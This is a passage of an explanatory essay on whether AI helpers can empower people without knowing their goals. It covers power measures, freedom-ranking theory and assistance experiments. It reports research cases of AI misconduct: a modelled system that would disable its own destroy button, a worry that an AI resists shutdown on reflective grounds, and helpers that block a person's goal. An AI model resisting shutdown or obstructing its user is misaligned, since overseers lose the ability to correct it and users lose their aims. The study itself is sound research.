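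W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, summed over all the goals g she might have

V(g) is the probability that Ana would achieve goal g if she tried, given her limited skill and knowledge and what other people are likely to do. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, usually 2, so that reliable success counts for more. If Ana can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 and her power is 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1 and her power is 0 bits.

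The measure differs from empowerment when the person doesn't know what their actions will do. Suppose Ana's two taxi buttons work perfectly but have no labels. Her empowerment is 1 bit, because her choice of button fully determines the destination. But she has to guess which button to press, so she reaches the place she wants only half the time. The sum is (½)² + (½)² = ½, and her power is −1 bit. Labels would raise it to 1 bit. A system that follows this measure would label its buttons and, more generally, make binding promises about how it will respond to her instructions.

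Limited rationality also changes how many options are worth offering. Suppose the AI system can show Ana a list of health insurance plans, each suited to a different goal, and she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2. As the list grows, it is more likely to include the plan she needs, but she is less likely to pick that plan if it is there.

| Plans on the list | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Empowerment (bits) | Heitzig and Potham's power, ζ = 2 (bits) |
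|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 2.58 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 4.32 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 13% | 5.64 | −0.22 |

Heitzig and Potham find that the best number of plans to give her is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which comes to 6.4 here. A system that maximized empowerment would instead give her as many plans as it could find.

The drawback of this realism is that, to calculate V(g), the system needs to know what Ana would do if she had goal g. That is Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, and the system can't infer it from her behaviour, just as it can't infer her reward function. Heitzig and Potham's system doesn't have to guess which goal Ana has, but it does have to assume that she is roughly competent at pursuing it.

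In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) give the measure a firmer basis by listing conditions that any measure of one person's power should meet and proving that only formulas of this type meet them all. The preference for reliable success requires ζ to be above 1. The logarithm follows from the condition that power add up when someone's life divides into parts that don't affect each other, so a person with 1 bit in her work and 2 bits at home has 3 bits in total. The paper also adds up power across many people.

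They also require neutrality, meaning that only the probabilities of success matter, not which goals they belong to. Ana's chance of seeing her mother before she dies counts as much as her chance of being in the stockroom at noon. Without neutrality, someone would have to decide how much weight each goal gets in the formula. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list of goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general. The system could then avoid building a profile of Ana, but it would still rely on information about what people tend to want.

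### Why empowerment might be almost enough

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argues for the much larger claim that empowering people is nearly everything an aligned AI has to do. He asks readers to imagine themselves in a thousand or a million years, and suspects that, whatever they value, they would at least want the option of becoming healthier, wiser and richer.

The argument depends on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different long-term goals tend to need the same means. AI researchers usually raise it as a warning that AI systems may seek power for themselves, but Cannell uses it to argue for empowering people. If almost any long-term goal Ana might have requires more ability to shape her future, a system can help her by increasing that ability without first identifying her goal. He also thinks people evolved many of their drives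 for this reason. On his account, curiosity, the desire for status and even fun are largely ways of gaining empowerment, although sexual attraction is a major exception.

The "almost" in Cannell's title allows for short-term pleasures. If Ana spends 100 dollars on a good dinner, she has 100 dollars less to use later, so a system that optimized only for her long-term empowerment would always advise against it. Cannell accepts this and proposes modelling people's short-term enjoyments separately, which he expects to be much easier than modelling their long-term values.

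Instrumental convergence is a good reason to start by gathering means, but it doesn't determine when to stop. If the system always plans another ten years ahead, Ana will always have something to gain by saving for longer. Cannell's question about wealth also excludes anyone whose culture stigmatizes it. Ana's religious order might fall under that exception, but a nun could reply that her vow of poverty is part of what she values.

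Ana may not need more influence while she is undecided. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) reports a talk in which Abel compared empowerment with *plasticity*, which is roughly how much an agent's experience shapes what it does. He proved that no agent can maximize both at once. The proof concerns abstract agents, and it is not obvious how close people come to such limits. But if a similar trade-off applies to Ana, a system that maximized her empowerment would leave less room for a retreat or a conversation to change her mind, and she is supposed to reach a decision through such experiences.

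### How far ahead the system should look

Every version of the measure requires someone to choose a time horizon, and Ana's best option can depend on that choice. Suppose she is considering a two-year accountancy course that would take up most of her free time. Without the course, she could bring about any of 4 outcomes within one year and any of 8 within five. With it, she could bring about any of 2 within one year and any of 16 within five. The course therefore lowers her empowerment from 2 bits to 1 over one year but raises it from 3 bits to 4 over five.

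Choosing a very long horizon doesn't solve the problem. If a roundabout route connects all six rooms of the shop, Ana can reach any of them from anywhere, given enough steps. Unlocking a door between two of them then adds nothing to her long-run empowerment, even if it saves her ten minutes every day. As the horizon grows, differences she could eventually undo stop affecting the calculation. The system would protect her from death and permanent disability but have no reason to spare her five years of avoidable hardship.

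Discount factors avoid a sudden cutoff by giving later outcomes gradually less weight. Heitzig and Potham use one to set how much value a goal loses if Ana reaches it later, and another to set how much her future power counts compared with her power now. They also require that an equal delay to all her goals leave the system's ranking of situations unchanged, which helps keep it from neglecting the distant future. But the accountancy course delays some of Ana's goals and speeds up others, so the answer still depends on the numbers the designers choose. Myers and colleagues' theorem requires a discount factor γ close to 1, but their experiments mostly used 0.9. A version that considered only the next step did much worse.

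The right horizon depends partly on Ana. At thirty and in good health, she might want the system to plan for decades. If she learned she had a year to live, a system with a five-year horizon would build up options she could never use. The system can estimate how long she is likely to live without knowing her values, but it can't work out from that how much she minds waiting.

### When Ana wants to use an option

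Suppose Ana decides to enter the order. Today she can give her savings to the order or put them into the business, and that choice is worth 1 bit. After she takes her vows, she loses that choice, along with most of what the money could have bought. Under the deferral view, the system would now hand over the savings, because she has decided what they are for. A system that only tries to keep her empowerment high has no reason to do so, now or later. Myers and colleagues recognize this danger, pointing out that parents of a young child have far fewer choices of holiday, and that nobody wants an AI assistant to stop families from having children.

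Defenders can reply that refusing to help would also take away an option. If the system will carry out whichever choice Ana makes, she can be sure of achieving either goal, and she has 1 bit of power on Heitzig and Potham's measure. If it would always block the gift to the order, she can only choose the business and has 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham conclude that their system would sometimes ask her to confirm an instruction but would eventually obey.

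Their 2026 paper includes a formula for how often the system should ask a person to confirm a choice. Suppose Ana gives the wrong answer by mistake one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. Her chance of getting what she meant to choose, discounted for delay, is 0.891 if the system obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. The system should therefore ask once and then do what she says. An empowerment-maximizing system would have no reason to ask, because the measure does not account for human error.

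This example depends on three favourable conditions. The system has committed in advance to obeying a confirmed instruction, it gives no weight to the power Ana will have afterwards, and her errors are slips that occur independently of each other. Asking again wouldn't help with her weekly reversals, because in a religious week she would confirm the gift every time she was asked.

If the system does give weight to Ana's later power, it could become less likely to help her at all. Heitzig and Potham discuss a system that can give someone the means to harm themselves. It compares the power the person gains from having the means with the power they would lose by using them, and provides the means only if the person will most probably not use them. On their measure, a vow of poverty resembles self-harm because it is a voluntary and lasting loss of power. This seems to imply that the system would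 be less likely to make the vow possible the more certain Ana is to take it.

Ana might also want to delete the system, for example because the order doesn't allow it. In a simple model, Heitzig and Potham find that the system would usually disable a button that destroys it, because she would permanently lose its help. It would normally leave a pause button working, unless it expected her to use the buttons too often or considered its help too valuable to interrupt. They say it is unclear whether this behaviour is undesirable, because it occurs only when it increases human power as they measure it. But their measure counts being unable to get rid of an assistant as one lost option among many, while most people would say that a person in that position has lost power.

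Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in the 2026 paper. The system could begin by giving all of Ana's possible goals equal weight, then adjust the weights as it learns what she wants. Suppose that keeping her savings gives her a 90 per cent chance of succeeding in either life. Giving them to the order now makes success there certain but rules out the business. With ζ = 2, waiting scores 0.9² = 0.81 whatever the weights are, while giving the savings to the order scores the same as the weight on that goal. The system therefore waits when the weights are equal, and hands over the money once the order has more than 81 per cent of the weight. Ana could then use her savings for the life she has chosen, but only if the system had correctly inferred her choice.

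## The case that safety and resources cannot be chosen without values

Heitzig and Potham's compromise works only if the system infers what Ana wants, which the options view was meant to avoid. Supporters of the values-first view expect every version of the proposal to need the same kind of inference. They argue that a helper can't keep someone safe or build up her resources without some account of what matters to her, because that account determines which dangers and resources count.

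### Side effects

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a person's wishes, makes a general argument that engineers can't solve safety first and add human values afterwards. He starts from a test that Yudkowsky proposed, in which an AI must put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate, without killing everyone. The task seems to have nothing to do with ethics, so an AI that did it safely would apparently show that safety can be solved before values.

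An AI cannot copy a strawberry cell by cell without affecting the world. It orders equipment, people react to the news that it exists, and even its smallest movements eventually alter the weather. We can therefore ask it only to avoid large or dangerous effects, and physical size is a poor guide to which effects those are. Armstrong imagines an AI that discovers its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that the planets' orbits will shift within a billion years. Killing every human being would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison, so an AI that cared only about displaced mass might accept our deaths in order to restore the balance.

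People are indifferent to many enormous effects. If Ana's system delays a train by a minute, different couples may meet and different children may be born, but few would blame the system. Yet people care intensely about some tiny effects, such as whose name is on a bank account. Armstrong concludes that an AI needs human values to tell acceptable effects from bad ones, and that almost everything it does involves a trade-off between them. Even after the strawberries are finished, it has to decide who, if anyone, may use the machinery it built.

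Greater foresight makes the problem harder. One commenter pointed out that people leave the weather to luck only because they can't control it. An AI trying to make an apple fall off a table might foresee that running a fan would do it but would also eventually steer a hurricane, so it couldn't treat the hurricane as luck. Armstrong replied that people would still be indifferent to most changes, such as the same weather arriving six days late. But the AI would have to know which features of the weather people care about before it could ignore the rest.

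This is awkward for the deferral view, because the complicated plans its AI systems are supposed to carry out to gain influence while people think would have very large side effects.

### How much the system has to know

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agrees with Armstrong that which effects are dangerous depends on human values, and that any safe AI will contain some information about them. But he thinks this implies little, since even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, contained a great deal of such information. He sees no reason why designers would have to build in all of human values. An AI could behave as a well-meaning human assistant would, which requires some knowledge of the person but no answers to exotic philosophical questions.

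Armstrong offered a test case in which an AI knows that its actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, and either design would put the world in an unfamiliar situation. Shah's AI would describe both outcomes to the person and ask which she wants. If her answer depended on the order of the questions, it would ask how she wants to be consulted. If that failed too, it would pick at random or take an average. If there was no time to ask, it would make its best guess. Shah expects most such cases to be unlikely, solvable by deferring to the person, or not very important.

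This reply doesn't fit Ana's case well. People choose between a vocation and a family business without any advanced technology. Deferring to her produces one answer this week and the opposite next week. Averaging the two answers would split her savings evenly, which loses half their value whichever life she wants. She might also feel that the wrong choice had wasted her life.

Wei Dai raised another difficulty. Someone might threaten to create vast suffering in computer simulations unless a person hands over most of her resources. She might be able to dismiss the threat if she knew how much weight to give simulated suffering, but more threats work on her while she is unsure. Shah partly conceded the point, agreeing that full knowledge of human values would help here in a way that an AI's good intentions would not.

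A different commenter defended Shah's position by comparing two instructions a person might give an assistant. The first is to help as much as possible while staying well away from anything the person would find catastrophic, and to do nothing when in doubt. The second is to turn all the person's preferences into a single function and do whatever scores highest. The commenter considers the first an ordinary job and the second extremely hard, arguing that an AI could learn what people find uncontroversial by watching a lot of videos, and that restricting it to such actions would be no harder if the norms were complicated. Armstrong doubts that the two jobs are so different. He thinks an AI that knows which trade-offs are acceptable in making a cup of tea would already know most of what full alignment requires.

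The cautious assistant is safe only where inaction is harmless, and the commenter accepts that people shouldn't let such an AI run an electric grid or drive a car. Looking after Ana is similar, because she may lose her savings or her life if the system does nothing while her insurance lapses or a blood clot forms in her leg. The system must sometimes act when it is unsure, so it has to judge which mistakes would be worse for her.

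### What counts as safe

Marta climbs in the Alps every summer. A system that minimized her risk of death would try to keep her at home. Checking her harness and warning her about storms would serve her better, because she accepts the dangers of the mountain but not the danger of a faulty buckle. Accident statistics don't show which risks she accepts, since the buckle and the climb might each carry a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. The system also needs to know why she climbs. Hiring a guide would make her safer, but it would spoil the trip if she goes for the solitude, whereas she might be glad of the company if she goes for the summit.

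A defender of deferral can reply that Marta has already decided to climb, so the system only has to respect her decision. That reply is harder to apply to someone who can't currently decide anything. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness arrives at a hospital unconscious and bleeding, with a signed card in his wallet on which he refuses blood transfusions. Option value seems to favour the transfusion, because he can reconsider his religion later if he lives and can't if he dies. But he believes that accepting blood is a grave sin, and he signed the card to prevent it. If the system keeps him alive with a transfusion so that he can decide later, it overrules the decision he already made.

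The card supports Shah, because the system can read it without a theory of the man's whole life. But the system still has to judge whether the card represents what he wants. If he signed it at nineteen and has rarely attended a service since, the card might record a conviction he still holds or one he has lost, and medical knowledge doesn't help to tell which. Christiano, Cotra and Xu take borderline cases of safety as a sign that something has already gone wrong, but this one could come up in an ordinary hospital without anyone making a mistake.

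### What counts as a resource

In the earlier calculation, investing Ana's savings was worth 90 units in either life. This assumed that a nun would see the delay as no worse than a late gift. But she might believe that spending the year getting richer was itself a failure to live as God had called her to. If that made investing worth another 60 units less to her, it would be worth only 30.

If p is the probability that she becomes a nun, investing is now worth 90 − 60p on average. Giving the money to the order is worth 100p, and putting it into the business is worth 100(1 − p). The system should now wait only if p is between 25 and about 56 per cent, whereas before the range was 10 to 90 per cent. If holding the money reduced the value to a nun by more than 80 units, waiting would never be the best choice. So the system can't decide whether to wait without knowing how she would feel about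 the money in the meantime.

The best-known reason to think a helper can ignore such feelings is Rawls's idea of primary goods, the things he thought rational people want whatever else they want. He used them to compare people's shares of income, liberties and opportunities without judging their ways of life. Ana's system needs something similar. She can give the money away if she turns out not to want it, but if she does so on the day she takes her vows, she will still have held it for a year.

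The economist Amartya Sen objected that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. A woman who uses a wheelchair might have to spend $30,000 on ramps and a lift before she can move around a house that her neighbour can use as it is. If they had equal savings, she would still be less able to live there. Similarly, Ana could use her savings to open a second shop, but after a vow of poverty she couldn't spend them on herself.

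Sen prefers to look at capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. This is close to the options view, but someone still has to decide which abilities matter and how much. The simplest way to avoid that decision is to count the options, giving each the same weight.

### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, studied what ranking sets of options by freedom commits us to. An opportunity set contains all the options open to a person, who will pick exactly one. Pattanaik and Xu propose three axioms for such a ranking:

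- *No choice:* any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom.
- *Expansion:* a set of two options offers more freedom than a set containing only one of them.
- *Independence:* adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They prove that only one transitive ranking meets all three. A ranking is transitive if, whenever A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, A also offers at least as much as C. The one that qualifies ranks sets by their number of options, so set A offers at least as much freedom as set B exactly when A has at least as many members.

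For example, Ana's niece Clara is sixteen and can keep two careers open, either cello and violin or cello and nursing. The no-choice axiom implies that violin alone and nursing alone offer equal freedom. The independence axiom implies that they stay equal when cello is added to both, so {cello, violin} ties with {cello, nursing}. Repeating these steps shows that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom, and the expansion axiom then ranks larger sets above smaller ones.

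Pattanaik and Xu call counting "naive" in their summary. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2004) reports that many people, including Pattanaik and Xu, have found it too naive. The theorem is useful because it shows that anyone who rejects counting has to give up an assumption that looked harmless.

The options view has the same problem. When actions always work, channel capacity also ranks sets by the number of outcomes a person can reach. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives Clara 1 bit of power in both cases, because she can be certain of achieving either of two goals.

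The tie is hard to accept because a cello and a violin are so alike. The violin adds little for someone who already has the cello, but a great deal for someone who otherwise has only nursing, so independence is the obvious axiom to reject. Without some correction for similarity, a system could find Ana a hundred nearly identical shops to rent and appear to have helped her far more than if it had found her a place in a convent.

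Sen rejects the no-choice axiom instead. *Ranking Sets of Objects* quotes an example in which he wants to walk home from the office. In one situation he can only hop on one leg, and in the other he can only walk normally. Both situations give him one option, yet Sen finds it absurd to say that he has as much effective freedom when he has to hop. He concludes that we can't judge effective freedom without considering what people prefer.

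Counting options also leaves out why an option is missing. *Ranking Sets of Objects* compares a man who can't become a footballer because the state bars Black people from playing with one who can't because of a physical disability. Both men lack the same option, but the one barred by the state has arguably lost more freedom. Likewise, Ana could reasonably object more strongly if her AI system closed off the convent than if the convent were full.

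Money raises a further difficulty because Ana can divide it in endlessly many ways. Pattanaik and Xu later considered ranking such sets by measures such as volume, which for a single amount of money is the length of the range. Suppose her brother needs 40,000 dollars for a lease. Being able to invest any amount from 0 to 30,000 dollars would not cover it, but being able to invest any amount from 30,000 to 60,000 would. The two ranges have the same length, so the system needs information about what the money is for to determine which is more useful.

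### Which options deserve to count

Pattanaik and Xu also tried to account for similarity. Ryan (2012) explains in *Freedom of Opportunity* that they sort a set of options into groups whose members are all similar to one another, using as few groups as possible, and base the set's value on the number of groups. The cello and the violin form one group, while the cello and nursing form two, so Clara's sets no longer tie. But someone has to judge which options are similar. Two health insurance plans that differ in one clause are practically the same for most people, but very different for someone who needs the treatment that clause excludes.

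Other economists ask which options a person might have reason to pick. *Ranking Sets of Objects* also describes the work of Jones and Sugden, who use the preferences that reasonable people could have in the person's position. An option is significant if at least one of these people would prefer it to everything else in the set. Adding an option increases freedom if the option is significant, and otherwise makes no difference. A system could apply this rule without knowing which of these preferences Ana has.

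Jones and Sugden show that the rule conflicts with the no-choice axiom whenever all reasonable people prefer one option to another. Suppose they all prefer walking to hopping. If someone can only hop, letting him walk as well adds a significant option and makes him freer, but if he can only walk, letting him hop as well adds no freedom. He ends up with the same two options either way, so he must have been freer when he could only walk than when he could only hop. The no-choice axiom implies that he was equally free in both cases. Anyone who keeps the rule therefore has to accept that some single options are better than others.

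Defenders of counting might answer that freedom matters for reasons other than satisfying preferences. John Stuart Mill, for instance, thought that making choices develops a person's abilities. But *Ranking Sets of Objects* points out that choosing between a good apple and a rotten one requires little ability, so even someone who values freedom for Mill's reason needs a way to tell significant choices from trivial ones.

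Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option essential if removing it would leave the person with less freedom. On one interpretation, an option is essential if at least one of the person's "different selves" would consider it best. To compare two sets of options, Puppe and Xu combine them, find the essential options in the combined set, and see which original set contains more of those. If every option is essential, this is the same as counting the options in each set.

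Their method can produce a circular ranking, as an example adapted from theirs shows. Ana could have three mediocre shops, each with its own advantage, or two convents, or one excellent shop that is better than all three mediocre ones in every respect. The three mediocre shops rank above the two convents, by three essential options to two. The two convents rank above the excellent shop, by two to one. But the excellent shop ranks above the mediocre ones, because none of them is essential once the excellent shop is available. A system that followed this ranking could keep swapping Ana's opportunities forever, and each swap would count as an improvement.

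### Choosing for several possible selves

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. For someone who knew what she would want, a set would be only as good as its best option, and she would gain nothing by keeping an inferior one open. But people often prefer having two options to having either alone. Kreps proves that, under certain conditions, someone who values flexibility in this way behaves as if she were uncertain about her future tastes.

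We can write the value of a set A as

value of A = Σ p(s) × (the highest u(x, s) for any option x in A), summed over all possible future selves s

Here p(s) is the probability that Clara becomes self s, and u(x, s) is how highly that self rates option x. Suppose she is equally likely to become a musician or to lose interest in music. The musician rates the cello 10, the violin 9 and nursing 0. The other self rates them 1, 1 and 10.

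| Careers she keeps open | The musician gets | The other self gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cello and violin | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Cello and nursing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Violin and nursing | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |
| All three | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The two sets that tied by counting now score 5.5 and 10. Adding the violin to {cello, nursing} doesn't raise the score, because neither self would pick it. If Clara had only nursing, which scores 5 alone, adding the violin would raise the score to 9.5. The value of an option therefore depends on what else is available, which violates the independence axiom.

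Here the system only needs to know roughly what Clara might come to want, which is much less than it would need to predict her final choice. As long as neither self prefers the violin to both of the other careers, {cello, nursing} does at least as well as {cello, violin} for any probabilities and any ratings.

Other comparisons are more sensitive to small changes. If Clara had to choose between a music school that taught both instruments and a nursing course, music would win by 5.5 to 5. But if the chance that she loses interest in music rose from 50 to 53 per cent, nursing would win. The result also depends on how the two selves' ratings compare, and there is no obvious way to check whether a 10 from one self is worth as much as a 10 from the other.

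We can't settle this by watching how Clara chooses. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that standard models of this kind can't separate a person's possible tastes from her beliefs about which tastes she will have. If we halved the musician's probability to a quarter and doubled her ratings, then raised the other self's probability to three quarters and cut its ratings by a third, every set would keep the same value. Clara's efforts to keep nursing open could therefore mean that she thinks she will probably want it, or that she would want it very much.

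The difference matters when the system learns something new. For example, evidence that Clara faints at the sight of blood should change the probabilities but perhaps not the ratings. Sadowski tries to separate tastes from beliefs by letting people's choices between sets depend on outside circumstances.

### What it means to stay in control

A supporter of deferral might hope to avoid these problems by acting on Ana's simpler wishes. She may not know what she wants from life, but she presumably wants to keep control of her money and to be well informed when she decides. Christiano and Wei Dai discussed such wishes at length in the comments on Christiano's (2019) *The strategy-stealing assumption*.

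Wei Dai's main worry there was competitiveness. Christiano answered that by a short-term preference he meant something more like making the user money and ensuring that she stays in control of the company and its profits, not a request like starting a car company. Wei Dai then suspected him of using "short-term preferences" in two ways. In earlier essays, serving them might mean scheduling an appointment for Tuesday or fixing a particular bug, but the phrase seemed to cover much broader aims when Christiano argued that aligned AI could keep up with unaligned AI. Christiano replied that he intended the narrower designs for a step in training, not for the AI people would finally use. He later admitted that one earlier essay had used the terms confusingly.

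In his reply to Wei Dai, Christiano also made a larger concession to the values-first view. He granted that a user often can't tell whether she is in control, so the AI has to interpret her wishes to be in control and well informed as she would understand them on reflection. Ana's phone might show her full balance even though the system has put the money into a fund she can't withdraw from for five years. Today she would say she controls the money, but she wouldn't if she had read the contract. On Christiano's account, the system should go by what she would say after reading it.

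This makes "short-term" a slightly misleading name. The commenter riceissa listed six things it could mean, including how far ahead the preference looks and how much the person has reflected. Christiano said he meant preferences about the near future, but interpreted with a lot of reflection. Another commenter, abramdemski, asked whether an AI serving these preferences would give people junk food, since they like it and avoid it only for their later health. Christiano answered that people rank near-term events partly by their long-term consequences. If so, Ana's wish to keep her savings this month already depends on what she thinks she could use them for.

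What a person would want on reflection can also conflict with what they say they want now. Wei Dai worried that an AI might conclude that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, and then resist when she tried to turn it off. Christiano thinks an AI that understands people well enough should be right about this on average, but that designers may still want it to accept correction as a safeguard. Ana could then stop a system that was mistaken about her, though she would sometimes stop one that was right.

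Christiano believes that even a system that understood nothing about its user could pursue something useful for many long-term goals. He also says the system should gather resources without causing losses the user would consider serious. Ana's system can't follow that advice until it knows whether she would consider a year of wealth a serious loss.

### How far rough agreement goes

Jones and Sugden's idea of reasonable preferences could make "the basics" more precise. The system could consider every preference a reasonable person might have in Ana's position and act whenever all of them favor the same choice. They would all favor renewing her insurance, stopping a fraudulent payment and treating a blood clot, since a nun and a shop owner both need to stay alive and neither wants to be robbed. Most decisions in an ordinary month are probably like these, so Shah has a good case that few require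 a complete account of someone's values.

The reasonable preferences conflict over the savings, so the system cannot decide by unanimity. Leaving the money alone suits a future shop owner much better than a nun who feels burdened by it. The system needs at least a rough idea of how heavy that burden would be. If the burden were only 5 units, waiting would be best unless the probability of the convent was above about 86 per cent or below about 11 per cent, which is close to the original rule.

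Ana may be able to give this information before she decides. She can know how she would feel about the money as a nun without knowing whether she will become one, and she could ask women who have already taken the vow. The values-first view is less demanding than it first appears, because the system can ask what would matter to her in each life without asking her to choose between them.

Someone still has to decide which preferences are reasonable. Jones and Sugden take the list of reasonable preferences as given, and they allow that the person's own preferences may not be on it. If the designers left refusing blood off the list because most people find it unreasonable, the system would give the Jehovah's Witness a transfusion despite his signed card.

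## Whether help works when the helper does not know the goal

A helper might do well in practice without a list of reasonable preferences. Computer scientists have tested this by building assistants that try to increase what someone can do, then measuring how often that person succeeds. Economists and health researchers have run similar tests without AI by giving people money or housing with few or no conditions and following them for years.

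### Moving obstacles out of the way

Du and colleagues first tried their assistant, which gets extra reward for increasing a person's empowerment, on a simulated person in a grid. The person heads for a goal square but can't move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant can move them but doesn't know where the goal is. At the start, either two blocks trap the person in a corner or four blocks surround them in the centre. The goal's position varied randomly across 100 trials, and a trial failed if the person didn't reach the goal within 1,000 steps.

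The rival assistants used goal inference. Each kept a list of possible goals, either two squares or every square on the grid, and revised the probability of each goal as the person moved.

| Assistant | Success from the corner | Average steps | Success from the centre | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
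| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |

The averages leave out failed trials. Goal inference worked best with a short list of possible goals that included the true one. It then always succeeded, and from the centre it needed only about half as many steps as the empowerment assistant. But when the short list left out the true goal, it failed in almost half of the trials from the centre. Listing every square didn't prevent failures, because an assistant that was still unsure sometimes pushed a block onto the goal. The person would then wait beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information about the goal, so it never corrected its mistake.

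The same thing could happen to a system that worked from a list of reasonable preferences. A longer list is less likely to leave out what Ana wants, but a system that acts on its best guess from it can still seriously harm her. Du and colleagues point out that an assistant that switched to increasing empowerment at that point would have moved the block off the goal, and they suggest combining the two methods.

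*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) used a simpler measure. The helper tries to increase either the number of states another agent, the leader, can reach or the variety of states the leader is likely to reach. In one grid, the leader's goal is an apple behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. In another, the apple is at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the helper only has to keep out of the way.

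A helper that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future succeeded in both grids. But some helpers with a short horizon stood at the entrance to the corridor and kept the leader out. Few states can be reached from inside a dead end, so these helpers treated going in as a loss, even though the only thing the leader wanted was there. Ana's convent resembles that corridor because entering it rules out most other lives she could lead.

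Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' assistant in these grids, with horizons from 1 to 12 steps. The assistant opened the door only with horizons of two to five steps and left the corridor clear only with horizons of one or two. Two steps was the only setting that worked in both grids, and nobody could have identified it without knowing where the apples were. A helper that received a reward whenever the leader got the apple always succeeded. Franzmeyer and colleagues did not test a goal-inference assistant, because the available methods learn from expert demonstrations, which they did not assume existed.

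Franzmeyer and colleagues got better results in their larger games. In one, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader did about as well with a helper that increased its choices as with one that shared its reward for apples. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from three pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often when the helpers increased its choices than when they shared its score. The researchers suggest this was because the leader's choices change at every step, which gives the helpers constant feedback, whereas captures are rarer.

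In both games, though, the researchers calculated the leader's choices directly from its decision rule, so the helpers didn't have to learn them by watching. An assistant for Ana would not have access to her decision rule.

### Sharing a kitchen

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* made the block task harder by using up to ten blocks. With two blocks, an assistant trained to increase effective empowerment learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' assistant but eventually performed about as well. With more blocks, it did much better than Du and colleagues' assistant, which did worse than one that moved at random. The assistants that inferred goals or rewards also failed on all but the easiest version.

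Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare dishes together. A simulated cook that had learned by copying recorded play took the person's role, and the scores below are the rewards it earned in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
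| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The empowerment assistant outperformed the other assistants in every kitchen, but they were weak baselines. An assistant that acted at random did about as well as reward inference in two kitchens and far better in the third. The results are therefore weak evidence about how empowerment would compare with a good version of reward inference. The comparison with random behaviour is more informative, and the empowerment assistant did about 20 to 40 per cent better than random.

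In one simulated kitchen, the empowerment assistant waited for the cook to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. The assistant was following the cook's lead, as designed, but a helper that knew the aim was to serve soup might have finished the nearly full pot first. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their method on real people, who may behave differently from the simulated cook.

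### Landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues tested real people with a video game in which the player steers a lander onto a marked site. A software copilot could override the player's controls. It wasn't given the location of the landing site, but it had a record of the last 20 commands. One version also received a bonus based on the variance-based substitute for empowerment, which is quicker to calculate than empowerment itself.

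The first tests used simulated players. One player, which took a wrong action 30 per cent of the time, landed successfully in 11.6 per cent of attempts alone, 8.5 per cent with the ordinary copilot, and 30.7 per cent with the copilot that had the bonus. The bonus made almost no difference for another player, which often repeated its previous action and landed successfully in 37.3 per cent of attempts with the bonus and 38.4 per cent without it.

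Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, in varying order and without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the bonus, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. On average they felt more in control with it too, but that difference could have been due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of questions asked.

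Some players said that the bonus made the lander steadier but gave them less control over its sideways movement. If the bonus was too large, the copilot kept the lander hovering, because a landed craft can do very little. This prevented players from landing, which was their goal.

Both copilots earned a reward in training for landing at the right site, so either could have learned to guess where the player was heading. The study shows what the empowerment bonus added to such a copilot, but not that empowerment works better than a method designed to infer the goal.

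### Stopping where the next word is hard to predict

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often start well but keep writing past the point where the programmer had something else in mind. Ellis and colleagues wanted theirs to write the obvious part and stop before the next real decision.

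The method cuts a finished text at a random place. A language model then estimates how likely each continuation is, given only the text before the cut. The training example is the longest piece of the actual continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.

Suppose Ana has typed "After much thought I have" in a letter to the convent, and the finished letter continues "decided to join". The model gives "decided" a probability of 0.95, then "to" 0.9, then "join" 0.5. The running products are 0.95, 0.86 and 0.43. With a threshold of 0.8, the training example ends after "decided to", because adding "join" brings the product below the threshold. After training on many such examples, the assistant should suggest those two words and leave the next word to Ana.

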